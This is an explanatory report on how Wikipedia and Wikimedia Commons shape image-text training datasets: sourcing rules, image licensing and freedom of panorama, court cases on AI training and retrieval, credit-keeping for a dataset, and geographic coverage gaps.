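Both sides wanted several speakers and diverse viewpoints, and the Centre for Internet & Society admitted that some people would misuse oral citations. They disagreed about who may compare the speakers' accounts. Allowing volunteers to turn interviews into sources would let a village document its games, but it would also let a company cite interviews with its own customers or a hoaxer cite an interview with a friend. If only scholars can do it, a game that no scholar has studied stays out, even when thousands of people remember the rules.

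Van Dijk's point about memory is stronger for disputed events than for a game, whose rules many players can confirm independently. Supporters could also point out that the existing system did not keep out unsourced statements. Prabhala noted that editions in languages of the global South already had thousands of articles without citations, which most Wikipedia editors didn't notice because they couldn't read them.

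Fourteen editors joined the mailing-list discussion, which ended within a week without a clear consensus. The surr article survived but was still short ten years later. When Ford studied it, its only linked citation was a newspaper article, and the players' voices were gone. Ford concludes that editors actively decide what counts as knowledge, although they tend to see themselves as passive curators.

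The English edition's rules allow an audio recording as a source if a reliable publisher produced it and an archived copy exists. An oral history collection from a university or museum could therefore qualify, but this helps only the communities that such institutions have visited.

According to the show notes for *Live panel* (2026), an episode of the podcast All That We Touch, Wikipedia's rules prevent editors from citing oral knowledge, and this affects Indigenous knowledge most. Wikimedia Australia, the national association of Wikipedia volunteers and supporters, has adopted a new guide to Indigenous content for its own staff and projects. It recommends the guide to other editors, but the guide doesn't change Wikipedia's sourcing policy. An accompanying white paper is about how editors could recognise Indigenous oral histories as reliable sources, according to Terri Janke and Company,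 the law firm that led the work.

Some knowledge is also missing because its holders want to control it. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* contrasts unrestricted reuse with knowledge that belongs to a community and carries duties about who may share it. Casemajor (2019) describes similar tensions in a Canadian school project that led to an Atikamekw-language Wikipedia. The project gave students educational material in their own language, but the push to put all non-Western heritage online could conflict with a community's wishes. A free licence lets strangers reuse a picture of a ceremony for profit, and the community can't later withdraw that permission. Dataset builders would therefore be wrong to treat every absence as a gap to fill.

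### What Wikimedia Commons accepts

Commons has no notability test. A file only has to be one that could realistically serve an educational purpose, so Commons would accept a photograph of children playing surr even if Wikipedia had no article on the game. WIT would miss the photograph because its images come from Wikipedia articles. A collection that draws directly on Commons, such as PD12M, could include it if it was in the public domain.

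Wikimedia Commons rejects pictures whose Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or altered versions, even though these pictures are free to view and often free to copy. Many photographers choose such a licence because they are happy to share with teachers and bloggers but don't want companies to profit from their work.

Wikimedia Commons doesn't accept files under fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. Under its policy, volunteers delete such files on sight, because the law differs between countries and because fair use depends on context. A film still may be lawful in an article that analyses the scene but unlawful on a page about the actor's home town. Commons is a shared archive with no single context, so it can't rely on the exception.

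In explaining why its files must be free for commercial use, Wikimedia Commons names industrial research laboratories among those that would otherwise lose access. Researchers also could not process the files automatically without permission to alter them. The licensing rule that excludes some pictures therefore also makes the collection attractive to AI developers.

A photographer owns the copyright in a photograph and can give it away, but the maker of the thing in the picture may own a separate copyright. Someone who photographs a cereal box can't release the cartoon printed on it. The same applies to paintings, posters, book covers and many toys. Copyright doesn't protect a plain spoon or a logo that consists only of a simple word. Commons also allows protected works that are a minor, incidental part of a larger scene, such as a poster in the background of a street view.

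For this reason, Commons has many photographs of cars, tools and animals, but far fewer of the pictures people see on screens and store shelves. A model trained only on Commons files might recognize most steam locomotives from the 1920s but few cartoon characters from the 1990s.

### Local files that are not free

Some language editions fill part of this gap with their own files. The English edition accepts non-free files only if nobody could find or make a free picture for the same purpose, the picture clearly helps readers understand the article, and the file is small. A common guideline for size is about 100,000 pixels, or roughly 330 by 300. The German edition doesn't accept fair use, and the Spanish edition takes all its pictures from Commons.

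| Picture | On Commons | As a local file in the English edition |
|---|---|---|
| Painting by Rembrandt | Yes | Not needed |
| Painting by Picasso from 1950 | No | Sometimes, at low resolution |
| Still from a recent film | No | Sometimes, at low resolution |
| News agency's portrait of a living actor | No | No, because someone could take a free one |
| Close view of a recent building in France | No | Yes, because US law allows it |
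| Photograph by NASA | Yes | Not needed |

An article on a recent film may therefore show the poster in the English edition and no picture in the Spanish one. WIT's licence filter usually excludes the English copy, so readers of the English edition see more pictures than extraction programs can use.

### Buildings and sculptures

Architects and sculptors own copyright in their works, and a photograph of a building can count as a copy of it. Freedom of panorama is the exception that lets people publish pictures of works standing permanently in public places. The international copyright treaties don't require it, and the European Union leaves the choice to its members, so the rules vary by country.

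Germany allows commercial pictures of buildings and sculptures taken from public ground, but not from a ladder or an aircraft. Denmark allows commercial pictures of buildings, but only non-commercial pictures of public artworks. The Little Mermaid in Copenhagen remains under copyright until 2030, and the sculptor's heirs have sued newspapers that printed pictures of it. Estonia permits only non-commercial pictures in most cases. A non-commercial exception is of almost no use to Commons, because its licences must allow commercial use.

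For example, the design of the glass pyramid in the Louvre's courtyard is under French copyright until the end of 2089, because its architect, I. M. Pei, died in 2019. Since October 2016, French law has allowed private individuals to publish pictures of such buildings, but not commercially.

A visitor who wants to add a close-up of the Louvre pyramid to its Wikipedia article can release the photograph under a free licence, but not Pei's design, so Commons should refuse the picture. Commons can keep a wide view of the whole palace in which the pyramid is a minor part.

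The English edition follows US law, which lets anyone publish pictures of buildings visible from a public place. It can therefore host the close view locally, with a warning not to move it to Commons. An edition that follows French law would have to treat the same file as non-free, if it accepted non-free files at all. The Spanish edition could show only the wide view from Commons.

The dataset builders' licence filter depends on these labels. It would probably keep the English copy, which carries the visitor's free licence, and drop a copy labelled as non-free. WIT could therefore pair English captions with close views of the pyramid, and Spanish captions with views of the palace in which the pyramid is only a small triangle. A builder who uses a concept list doesn't face this particular problem.

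A change in the law can quickly change the supply of pictures. Belgium had no freedom of panorama until July 2016, so photographs of the Atomium, the giant model of an iron crystal built for the 1958 Brussels World's Fair, raised the same difficulty as those of the pyramid. Now people can publish photographs of it for any purpose, although its rights holders still demand fees for commercial use. In Sweden, court rulings in 2016 and 2017 removed most of the freedom.

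Artists' representatives argue against a broad exception on financial grounds. ADAGP, a French artists' collecting society, estimated that it would lose 3 to 6 million euros a year, or 10 to 19% of the fees it collects. In 2015, the European Parliament rejected a proposal to limit the freedom to non-commercial uses throughout the EU, after more than 460,000 people signed a petition against the proposal. A proposal to extend the broader version to all member states also failed.

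The number of pictures these rules keep out is hard to measure. Counting the files in Commons' public deletion log would give only a lower limit, because people who know the rules don't upload the pictures, and many who have one upload deleted don't try again. Comparing countries is difficult too, because Germany and France also differ in the number of volunteers, tourists and notable buildings.

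This pattern differs from the usual contrast between rich and poor countries. France is wealthy, much photographed and well covered in print, so its recent architecture easily passes the notability test, but copyright keeps out pictures of it.

### Portraits, government photographs and old art

Most professional portraits of living people belong to photographers, agencies or studios. The English edition doesn't accept them even as small non-free files, because a volunteer could in principle meet the person and take a free photograph. After the person dies, this is no longer possible, so editors often accept a non-free portrait.

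Whether Wikipedia has a picture of a living person depends largely on whether volunteers can get close enough to take one. They can photograph people who speak at conferences, play in public matches or appear at film festivals, but they rarely meet novelists who stay at home or engineers who work inside factories. The typical free portrait also shows its subject on a stage with a microphone, and a model might come to associate that setting with the person or the profession.

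Public bodies can close this gap for whole groups at once. Works that US federal employees create as part of their duties have no copyright in the United States, so Commons has large numbers of official portraits, NASA images, military photographs and pictures from national parks. The UK Parliament has released official portraits of its members under a free licence. Where a government keeps its rights, Commons may have only a blurred picture of a minister from a public event.

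These sources make American public life unusually visible. A photograph of a fighter aircraft is more likely to come from the US Air Force than from an air force that reserves its copyright. If a model recognises American aircraft better than others, US copyright law may be as much the reason as the interests of Wikipedia's volunteers.

Old art is plentiful because its copyright has expired. In most of Europe, protection ends 70 years after the artist's death, so the works of painters who died in 1955 or earlier are now out of copyright there. Picasso died in 1973, so his paintings remain under copyright in France until the end of 2043.

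A museum can still try to control photographs of old works. In 2009, the National Portrait Gallery in London threatened legal action after a volunteer copied more than 3,300 high-resolution images from its website to Commons. The gallery agreed that the paintings were out of copyright but claimed rights in the photographs. Commons kept the images, and the gallery didn't pursue the matter. In 2023, the Court of Appeal made clear in another case that a plain photograph of such a work creates no new copyright in England and Wales.

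As a result, older art is overrepresented on Commons. A program that extracts pictures of paintings will find many saints, kings and Dutch interiors, but much less from the last 70 years. Commons is missing a larger share of the work by artists from countries where modern painting began later than by artists from countries with many digitised old collections.

### Everyday life and other things the format leaves out

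A handful of photographs can illustrate an encyclopedia's one article on spoons, and they usually show clean examples on a plain background. A model that should recognise spoons in a drawer, in a child's fist or half hidden in soup benefits from thousands of messy examples, but editors would remove such photographs from the article as clutter.

Wikipedia covers scenes even less than objects. It has articles on breakfast and on homework, but none on a father making breakfast while a child finishes her homework. Nobody looks up such a moment in an encyclopedia, and no publisher has covered it. MS-COCO, by contrast, was designed to collect photographs of common objects in everyday surroundings.

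The rules of Commons add to the shortage of pictures of home life. Commons excludes private snapshots that have no educational purpose, and photographers normally need consent before publishing pictures of recognisable people in private places. These rules are sensible protections for families, but they leave Commons with more pictures of public buildings than of the insides of homes.

This gap occurs mainly in extracted datasets. MetaCLIP's concept list includes words such as "spoon" and "kitchen", but it may not include a cooking tool that has only a local name.

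Captions also leave out ordinary details that readers can see in the picture. The caption of a politician's portrait may give only a name and a year, without mentioning the blue jacket, the glass of water or the two people standing behind. Training on such pairs teaches a model to connect faces with names, but teaches it little about colours, positions or numbers of things.

Model-generated captions can add visual details, but they may also leave out the information Wikipedia was best placed to provide. A model may write "a man in a blue jacket at a lectern", for example, and omit the man's name. Keeping the Wikipedia text alongside the generated caption avoids that loss, provided the new description is correct.

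Sound and video are even scarcer. Music usually has separate rights for the composition and the recording, so a free recording of a recent song needs the consent of several people. Commons has long refused video in the common MP4 format because of patents, so contributors have to convert their files first. Most articles therefore use still pictures even for dances, animal movements and crafts. A photograph of the game surr could show eight children on a field, but a model would need the video to learn how the game works.

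## What do the licences require of someone who trains on the images?

Wikipedia's text has one main licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 (CC BY-SA 4.0), while each picture has its own. Captions in articles and file descriptions on Commons come under the text licence. Wikidata and the machine-readable fields on Commons, such as "depicts", can be reused without conditions. An image and its accompanying text can therefore have different terms. A NASA photograph has no copyright in the United States, but reusing a long caption under it requires crediting Wikipedia's editors. A caption like "Half Dome in winter" is probably too short for copyright to protect.

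| Label on the picture | Credit | Terms for sharing an adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 or public domain | Not required | Any |
| CC BY | Name the creator, link to the source and licence, note any changes | Any, as long as the credit stays |
| CC BY-SA | As for CC BY | The same or a compatible licence |

A guide for AI developers from Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes these licences, explains that the licence conditions apply only where copyright requires permission, and so not where an exception such as fair use covers the developer's use. Even a developer who needs the licence must give credit and share alike only when sharing the works or adaptations of them with the public. A company that copies BY-SA photographs to its own servers, trains a model there and releases nothing therefore doesn't have to meet either condition.

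The answer can change between copying the pictures, training the model and publishing what it produces.

### Copying pictures into a dataset

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The first allows research organisations to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders can't opt out. The second allows anyone with lawful access to copy works for mining, including for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

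A German case tested both exceptions on an image dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading a photograph from a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the research exception covered both creating and publishing the dataset of over 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The law firm Freshfields notes that the court also accepted the general exception, because the opt-out wasn't machine-readable. The case has since gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

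Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains that LAION's dataset provides links to the pictures, although LAION had to download the photograph to build it. The mining exceptions allow copying for analysis, but they don't generally allow a builder to publish the copies. A team that publishes the pictures themselves therefore usually needs the licences and must follow their terms.

The United States has no specific exception for mining, so its courts apply fair use, which weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the work's market. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* identifies the main issue as whether a use is transformative, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. In 2025, one court rejected the defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, where the developer had copied summaries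 of legal cases to build a competing research tool. Two other courts accepted it that year for training language models on books.

Photographers who use free licences would probably find it harder than publishers to show that training harms their market, because they already let companies use their pictures without payment. They could still argue that credit has economic value. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court recognised that people can gain economically from free licences even when nobody pays for the work.

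### Is a trained model an adaptation of its pictures?

If a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, a company that releases one trained on BY-SA photographs may have to license the model under BY-SA too. Anyone could then copy and change it.

Contributors have some reason to expect share-alike terms to cover models trained on their images. The licence notice on Commons file pages, such as the one for the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia v. US National Security Agency Complaint* (2023), applies share-alike to people who "remix, transform, or build upon the material". In everyday English, a model trained on a million photographs builds upon them. The full licence applies share-alike more narrowly, to adapted material, which must itself be subject to copyright, derive from the licensed work, and modify that work in a way that requires permission. Technical changes, such as converting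 a file to another format, don't count.

Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, found significant problems in applying the terms "adapted material" and "technical modification" to trained models, curated datasets and AI outputs. For example, the weights of a model like CLIP are numbers that training has adjusted slightly for each of millions of pictures, and nobody can identify a part that is a modified version of Iliff's Half Dome.

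European courts have ruled on the related question of whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, in November 2025, the English High Court found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). According to the law firm CMS, the court accepted that a model may in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, so software isn't exempt just because it is intangible. The court didn't decide whether the training itself was lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*.

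A Munich court reached a different result the same month in a case about song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court treated memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. The court also held that the mining exception didn't cover them, because a lasting copy serves no further analysis. According to Freshfields, critics accused the court of taking a short cut to hold OpenAI liable.

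The two rulings may conflict less than they seem to. A language model may learn to repeat, word for word, a popular lyric that appears on thousands of websites, while an image generator may see most photographs only a few times. This suggests that the risk of memorisation depends on repetition. Pictures that appear in many articles, such as official portraits, are more likely to be memorised than photographs of a village church, so dataset builders can reduce the risk by removing duplicates. Memorisation is hard to prove in models that only score how well an image and a text match, because they don't produce pictures.

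Even on the Munich court's reasoning, share-alike wouldn't necessarily cover the whole model. A memorised photograph is a copy of the licensed work, so someone who distributes the model might have to credit the photographer, but that doesn't necessarily make the rest of the model an adaptation of the photograph. Applying share-alike to the whole model would also create a conflict between licences. Some older files on Commons are available only under the GNU Free Documentation License, which has its own share-alike rule and isn't generally compatible with BY-SA, so a model trained on files under both licences could not satisfy both.

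Creative Commons recommends the broad reading only to developers who want to minimise their legal risk. According to its guide, following share-alike would mean putting publicly shared models or outputs based on BY-SA material under the same licence, even where copyright may not require it. A link to the source of the training dataset could be enough for credit.

Szkalej and Senftleben describe two options for the Creative Commons community. It can accept that copyright exceptions take priority, which gives developers great freedom but leaves share-alike with little effect on AI. Or it can reserve its rights against mining and offer a new licence that permits training on condition that developers share the trained model, the outputs or both on the same terms. The second option would work only where the law lets rights holders opt out, so it couldn't bind research organisations in the EU or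 developers whose training is fair use in the United States. It would also require developers to pass the conditions on to everyone who uses their models.

### When a model produces or fetches a picture

Copyright doesn't protect ideas or styles, so a user can publish a generated picture that only shows Half Dome from a familiar angle, or in a photographer's general style, without following the terms of the photographer's licence. If the picture closely reproduces the composition, light and details of one BY-SA photograph, publishing it may require credit and, if it alters the original, share-alike. The user may not know that the original exists, and most image generators don't identify the training pictures behind a result.

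Share-alike is also hard to apply to purely generated pictures. If a person contributes too little to an output, it has no copyright, and ERCIM News points out that nobody can then put it under a Creative Commons licence. Someone could still own rights in anything the output copied from an older photograph.

Chatbots can also find existing material on the web, copy it into the prompt and build an answer from it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. Unlike training, retrieval uses a particular work when the chatbot answers, and the work's source is known.

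The EU's Court of Justice is considering both training and retrieval in Like Company v. Google Ireland, which a Hungarian press publisher brought over Google's Gemini chatbot. The questions include whether training counts as reproduction and whether the general mining exception covers it (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). On 3 November 2026, an Advocate General, an adviser to the court, advised that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

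Politicians are also divided. CEPA, a policy research institute, reports that Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen has said the exception covers AI training, while the European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers obtain licences.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's brief

In the United States, the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over both training and retrieval. Judge Sidney Stein will decide whether the use of their works was fair. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department backed OpenAI on training, as Richer (2026) reports in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case*. The department wants courts to assess each use separately, so that a finding about training doesn't settle whether outputs infringe, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training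 in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

The Wikimedia Foundation submitted a brief on 29 October in support of neither side. Rijo (2026) reports in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the Foundation considers training likely to be fair use, but not the copying of web pages into a chatbot's answers. The Foundation also argues that scraping a page shouldn't count as a separate copyright "use", which would make it harder for publishers to hold OpenAI liable for the way it acquired their articles. The judge accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

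The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the Foundation's argument that too narrow a version of fair use could hold back tools that help open projects, while blanket fair use could lead to a more closed web. A more closed web would also leave Wikipedia's editors with fewer sources to cite.

The law professor Matthew Sag takes a view of scraping close to the Foundation's. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he treats the source of the training material as part of the question of market harm, not as a distinct use. He also considers it impossible to license content at the scale of the internet. Rijo is more sceptical of the Foundation and questions its claim that neither side had explored retrieval deeply.

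The case is about text, but the same distinction would matter for pictures. On the Foundation's view, a chatbot that fetches Iliff's photograph and shows it in an answer should credit Iliff and link to the licence, while a developer whose model has only learned from the photograph what Half Dome looks like wouldn't have to credit him. But the Foundation's view doesn't bind the photographers, who keep the copyright in their work, so any of them could still argue in court that training requires permission.

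### Creative Commons' advice in 2026

In September 2026, Creative Commons reviewed its advice to people who share their work and left it largely unchanged, according to its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*. It still recommends the most flexible licence that meets a person's goals. Its *CC License Guidance* explains that a stricter licence may restrict human readers without stopping AI companies, which may not need permission. For example, switching a labelled diagram to a licence that forbids changes could prevent a teacher from translating it, while a company continues to train on it under a copyright exception.

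The advice to photographers who want no AI use at all is not to share their work, because that is the only guarantee. Creative Commons is developing a less drastic option, CC Signals, which lets people state how they want AI systems to use their material. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* says that people often take a Creative Commons licence itself as permission for AI training. They are probably right about in-house training on a BY-SA photograph, because the licence allows copying for any purpose, but its conditions still apply to publishing the picture.

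### A worked case: one million pictures

Suppose a research team publishes one million pictures from Commons with their Wikipedia captions, and 600,000 of the pictures are under CC BY-SA, 250,000 under CC BY and 150,000 in the public domain or under CC0. The team must give credit for the 850,000 pictures under the first two licences. These licences allow credit in any reasonable form, so the team can distribute a table with one row per file alongside the dataset instead of printing names on the pictures.

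| What to record for each pair | Why |
|---|---|
| File name, page address and page number | To find the file again after someone renames it |
| Creator's name and preferred credit line | To give the required credit |
| Licence, version and link | To apply the right terms |
| Download date and revision of the file page | To prove which licence the page showed at the time |
| Checksum of the original file | To notice if someone replaces the picture |
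| Changes made, such as cropping | To tell users about them, as the licences require |
| Article, language edition and revision of the caption | To credit the text |
| Warnings about people, trademarks or heritage | To identify rights that the licence doesn't cover |

Programs can read much of this from Commons file pages. The page for Notanotheramy's *A Brief Guide on Using CC Licenses and CC Licensed Works* (2019), for instance, includes the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents.

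The consequences of a missing credit depend on the licence version. Under version 4.0, a reuser who forgets the credit regains permission by correcting the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Earlier versions end the permission with no such grace period, and some photographers have used this to demand money for small errors.

The team can't put a single licence on the whole dataset. A CC BY label, for example, would misstate the terms of the 600,000 BY-SA pictures. Those pictures don't impose BY-SA on the rest, because a collection of unaltered works isn't an adaptation of each one. Resizing a picture doesn't create an adaptation either, because it is only a technical change. But if the team paints over parts of a BY-SA picture or translates a BY-SA caption, it may have to release the new version under BY-SA.

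#### Releasing only links

The team could instead publish the captions, the table and the address of each picture, as Google did with WIT. The picture licences then affect the release much less, because the team isn't distributing copies of the pictures. The captions are still copied text and still need credit. The team also still needs a licence or an exception to download the pictures itself, as LAION did.

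When a dataset contains only links to images, everyone who downloads the images makes new copies and becomes responsible for them. A university in Germany and a company in the United States may therefore use the same list under different laws. Commons, rather than the dataset's publisher, also has to deliver the images. If 200 groups each downloaded one million images of 300 kilobytes, Commons would send 60 terabytes.

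The groups' datasets will also diverge over time. If volunteers delete 2% of a million files in the first year, a group that starts a year late gets at most 980,000 pictures. It can't exactly repeat an earlier experiment, and its results may differ for reasons unrelated to its model.

#### Deleted and relabelled files

If volunteers delete a photograph that the team has copied, the team needs to check the reason in the deletion log to see whether it may keep its copy. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so the team may keep a valid BY-SA photograph that volunteers deleted because it had no educational use. If they deleted it because the uploader had taken it from a news agency, the licence was never valid, and the team has no permission from the agency even though it relied on the label in good faith.

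The same distinction applies when a label changes. A photographer who switches from CC BY to BY-SA can't take back the first permission, so the team can rely on its record of the earlier page. But if an editor corrects the label because someone had overlooked a sculptor's rights, the old label doesn't protect the team.

A sensible team would compare its table with Commons every month or so, publish a list of withdrawn files and give each release of the dataset a version number. If the dataset is released only as links, a deleted picture automatically becomes unavailable to new users, but copies already downloaded remain. Neither method removes what a trained model has learned from the picture. The team can leave it out of the next training run, but retraining a large model to remove one photograph would rarely be practical.

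### Rights that a free licence doesn't settle

Photographers can license only their own rights. Someone who photographs a stranger at a festival can release the picture under CC BY, but the stranger has not agreed to any use of it. Under EU data protection law, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data, so a team needs a legal basis for processing it whatever the licence. Many countries and US states also let people object to commercial uses of their likeness, such as an advertisement that suggests they endorse a product.

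IBM ran into this problem in 2019, when it released about one million face pictures from Creative Commons-licensed photographs on Flickr, intended to make face recognition work better for more kinds of people. Many of those pictured didn't know about it, and some people sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting face scans. Having a copyright licence was no defence to that claim. In *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023), Creative Commons treated questions such as privacy and consent as beyond what its licences can settle.

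Heritage law can restrict pictures of very old works too. In Italy, public museums may charge for commercial use of images of their collections, even if the copyright expired centuries ago. In 2022, a court in Venice ordered the German company Ravensburger to stop selling a jigsaw of Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*. A court in Stuttgart held in 2024 that the Italian rules don't apply outside Italy. A team that distributes the drawing commercially may therefore face a claim in one country but not another, even though Commons correctly marks it as public domain.

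A free licence also doesn't settle the claims of Indigenous communities over pictures of their ceremonies. Where those claims rest on custom that no court would enforce as copyright, leaving the pictures out or asking the community first is a matter of ethics rather than licence compliance.

### Why contributors disagree

Some contributors object that AI companies use their pictures but ignore the licence terms. Someone who chose BY-SA asked for credit and for adaptations to stay free, and may see neither in a closed commercial model. Contributors also object to the competition. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) quotes the New York Times on how companies use Wikipedia "to train its own competitors", and argues that courts should count what society loses if the sources of information weaken. This argument is serious for Wikipedia as a whole, but harder to apply to a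 single photograph, which rarely competes with a model trained on it.

Others welcome the reuse. They chose a licence that permits reuse for any purpose, including commercial ones, and may care more about people recognising their town's bridge than about being credited. A model trained on their photograph might describe the bridge to a blind visitor. Creative Commons defends continued sharing because closing the commons would also hurt teachers, researchers and archivists.

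Objectors have little power over pictures they have already released, since they can't revoke the licences. They can stop uploading, but subjects that only one or two people photograph could then get no new pictures. CC Signals would give them a way to object without leaving. ERCIM News suggests that the EU's AI Act could make such signals binding well beyond Europe, but regulators or courts would first have to accept them as valid opt-outs. Until then, a company that doesn't need permission under copyright law could ignore them.

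## Which places, languages and cultures are thinly covered?

Relative to population, Wikipedia has few articles about Africa, the Middle East and most of Asia, and many about Europe. Much of the evidence comes from Mark Graham and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, who counted "geotagged" articles, meaning those with map coordinates, in 44 language editions. *Geotagging reveals Wikipedia is not quite so equal after all* (Graham, 2014) reports that 84% of these articles were about Europe and North America. Antarctica had 14,959, more than any African country, and Japan had just over 94,000, more than the Middle East and North Africa combined (88,342).

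In an earlier count, from 2011, Asia had 60% of the world's people and less than 10% of the articles, while Europe had about 10% of the people and nearly 60% of the articles. Europe therefore had roughly 36 times as many articles per person as Asia.

Geography Education's *The geographically uneven coverage of Wikipedia* (2015) reproduces an Oxford map on which slightly more than half of 3.34 million geotagged articles fall inside a circle with about 2.5% of the world's land. Part of this concentration comes from adding up articles across 44 languages, many of them European, so a French village with articles in 20 languages counts 20 times. But the English edition alone was also very uneven. Roughly 30,000 of its 928,000 geotagged articles (3.23%) were about Africa.

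The pattern persisted in 2018. A map by Martin Dittus and Graham for the Oxford Internet Institute showed that Africa had almost twice Europe's population but only 15% as many articles, or about a thirteenth as many per person.

### Newer figures

In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief communications officer, Anusha Alikhan, put Africa's share of Wikipedia articles at around 10%, according to allAfrica's *African Science and Tech 'Missing' From Wikipedia*. That is about half of Africa's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth. The older figure of 3.23%, from 2014, covers only geotagged articles in English, so the two figures don't show that Africa's share has tripled. The allAfrica article also has Alikhan saying that 15 billion people read Wikipedia, which is more people than exist, so its other round numbers should be treated with some caution.

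The Wikimedia Foundation measures the geography gap every month and publishes the data, according to Meta-Wiki's *Research:Knowledge Gaps Index/Measurement/Content*. That page lists the language measure as still in progress, but the Foundation's research team wrote up what it had learned about measuring the language gap and ended the project in the first half of 2025.

The most recent large count covers people rather than places. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) analysed records of 6.5 million people, downloaded on 6 August 2026. About 53% of the citizenship statements named a country in Western Europe or North America. These regions have 14% of the world's population, so they were overrepresented by a factor of 3.8, although Kronk's discussion gives 5.5. Only 38% of the people had a citizenship statement, so the share among all 6.5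 million could be quite different.

Some of the figures don't fit a simple division between rich and poor countries. Indonesia had 4.07% of the statements, slightly more than its share of the world's population. Norway had 3.39%, though it has less than 0.1% of the population. Czech made up over 7% of the statements about the languages people speak or write, though only about 0.15% of the world's population speaks it. Bulk imports from library catalogues or official registers would probably explain such peaks.

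Kronk found that only 2.5% of the birthplaces were rural, compared with 27.4% of the world's population, but the true share could be much higher. Kronk couldn't classify the birthplaces of another 508,270 people, often because the place had no coordinates in Wikidata. If all of those places were rural, the rural share would be about 24%, close to the world figure. Kronk recommends adding coordinates to small towns and villages, which suggests that many of the unclassified places are rural.

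Missing names affect builders of multilingual datasets more directly. Among these people, 68% had a Wikidata label in German, 18% in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. A program that looks up the Hindi name of the person in a photograph would therefore fail about four times out of five. All of them had an English label, possibly because the download included only people with one. If so, the study omits people whom Wikidata names only in other languages, and the real gap between languages could be smaller.

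### Where subjects lie, where editors live and who gets cited

A region may have few articles because it has few things to write about, because few editors live there, or because few publications cover it. One of these can be true without the others. Antarctica has no permanent residents, but it has thousands of named glaciers and capes, and many of the English articles on Antarctica copy their text from a US government gazetteer that anyone may reuse.

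The number of editors varies between regions even more than the number of articles. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, people in all of Africa made slightly fewer edits in 2014 than people in the Netherlands, and 7% as many as people in the United States. People in Israel and Iran together made more edits than those in the other 20 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. According to Alikhan, 2% of editors were from Africa in 2025.

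As a result, outsiders write much of what Wikipedia has on the less covered regions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that people in North America and Europe create most of the content about their own regions, while locals create only a small minority of the content about Latin America or the Middle East. An outsider may write a good article about a Kenyan town, but is less likely to have a photograph of its market or to know the local names for the goods sold there.

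Graham's *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?* (2014) attributes much of the variation in the number of articles about each country to its population, its number of broadband connections and the number of edits made from it. Much of the Middle East and North Africa had fewer articles than even these factors predict. Graham suggests that such countries may never have reached a critical mass of editors, or that people there may not regard Wikipedia as a legitimate place to write about their surroundings. The model can't show whether either explanation is right. It also can't show how far local editing causes coverage, since a country with many articles about it gives its residents more to edit.

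An article's sources may come from a different place than its editors, as when an editor in Nairobi cites a London newspaper. Waubonsee Community College's *Where does Wikipedia's information come from?* quotes researchers who studied where the information in four million articles about places came from, which they call its "geoprovenance".

*Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) cites a comparison of Wikipedia with the Global Terrorism Database for 2015. Wikipedia covered about 78% of terrorist attacks in Western countries, but only 28% of those elsewhere. The database relies largely on news reports, so journalists must have reported most of the missing attacks, and a total lack of sources can't explain why Wikipedia doesn't cover them. Many of the reports may have been too short to satisfy the notability test, or in languages that few editors read.

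### Pictures on the map

Maps of pictures need even more care than maps of articles, because a single upload can change them. Wikimedia Commons had 2.9 million images with coordinates in January 2012. The United Kingdom stands out on a February 2014 map of such images, *Geolocated images in Wikimedia Commons 2014-02-21.png*. Its maker, Zhuyifei1999, attributes this to Commons importing pictures from Geograph British Isles, whose volunteers try to photograph every square kilometre of Britain and Ireland. Training data from Commons would therefore include a great many pictures of British lanes and farm gates.

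The same skew appears outside Wikipedia. Panoramio, a photo-sharing site that Google owned and later closed, had more photographs of Italy than of all of Africa, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *A World's Panorama*. Africa is about a hundred times the size of Italy. Adding photographs from the wider web may therefore not fill the gaps in Commons, because many of the same places are missing from both.

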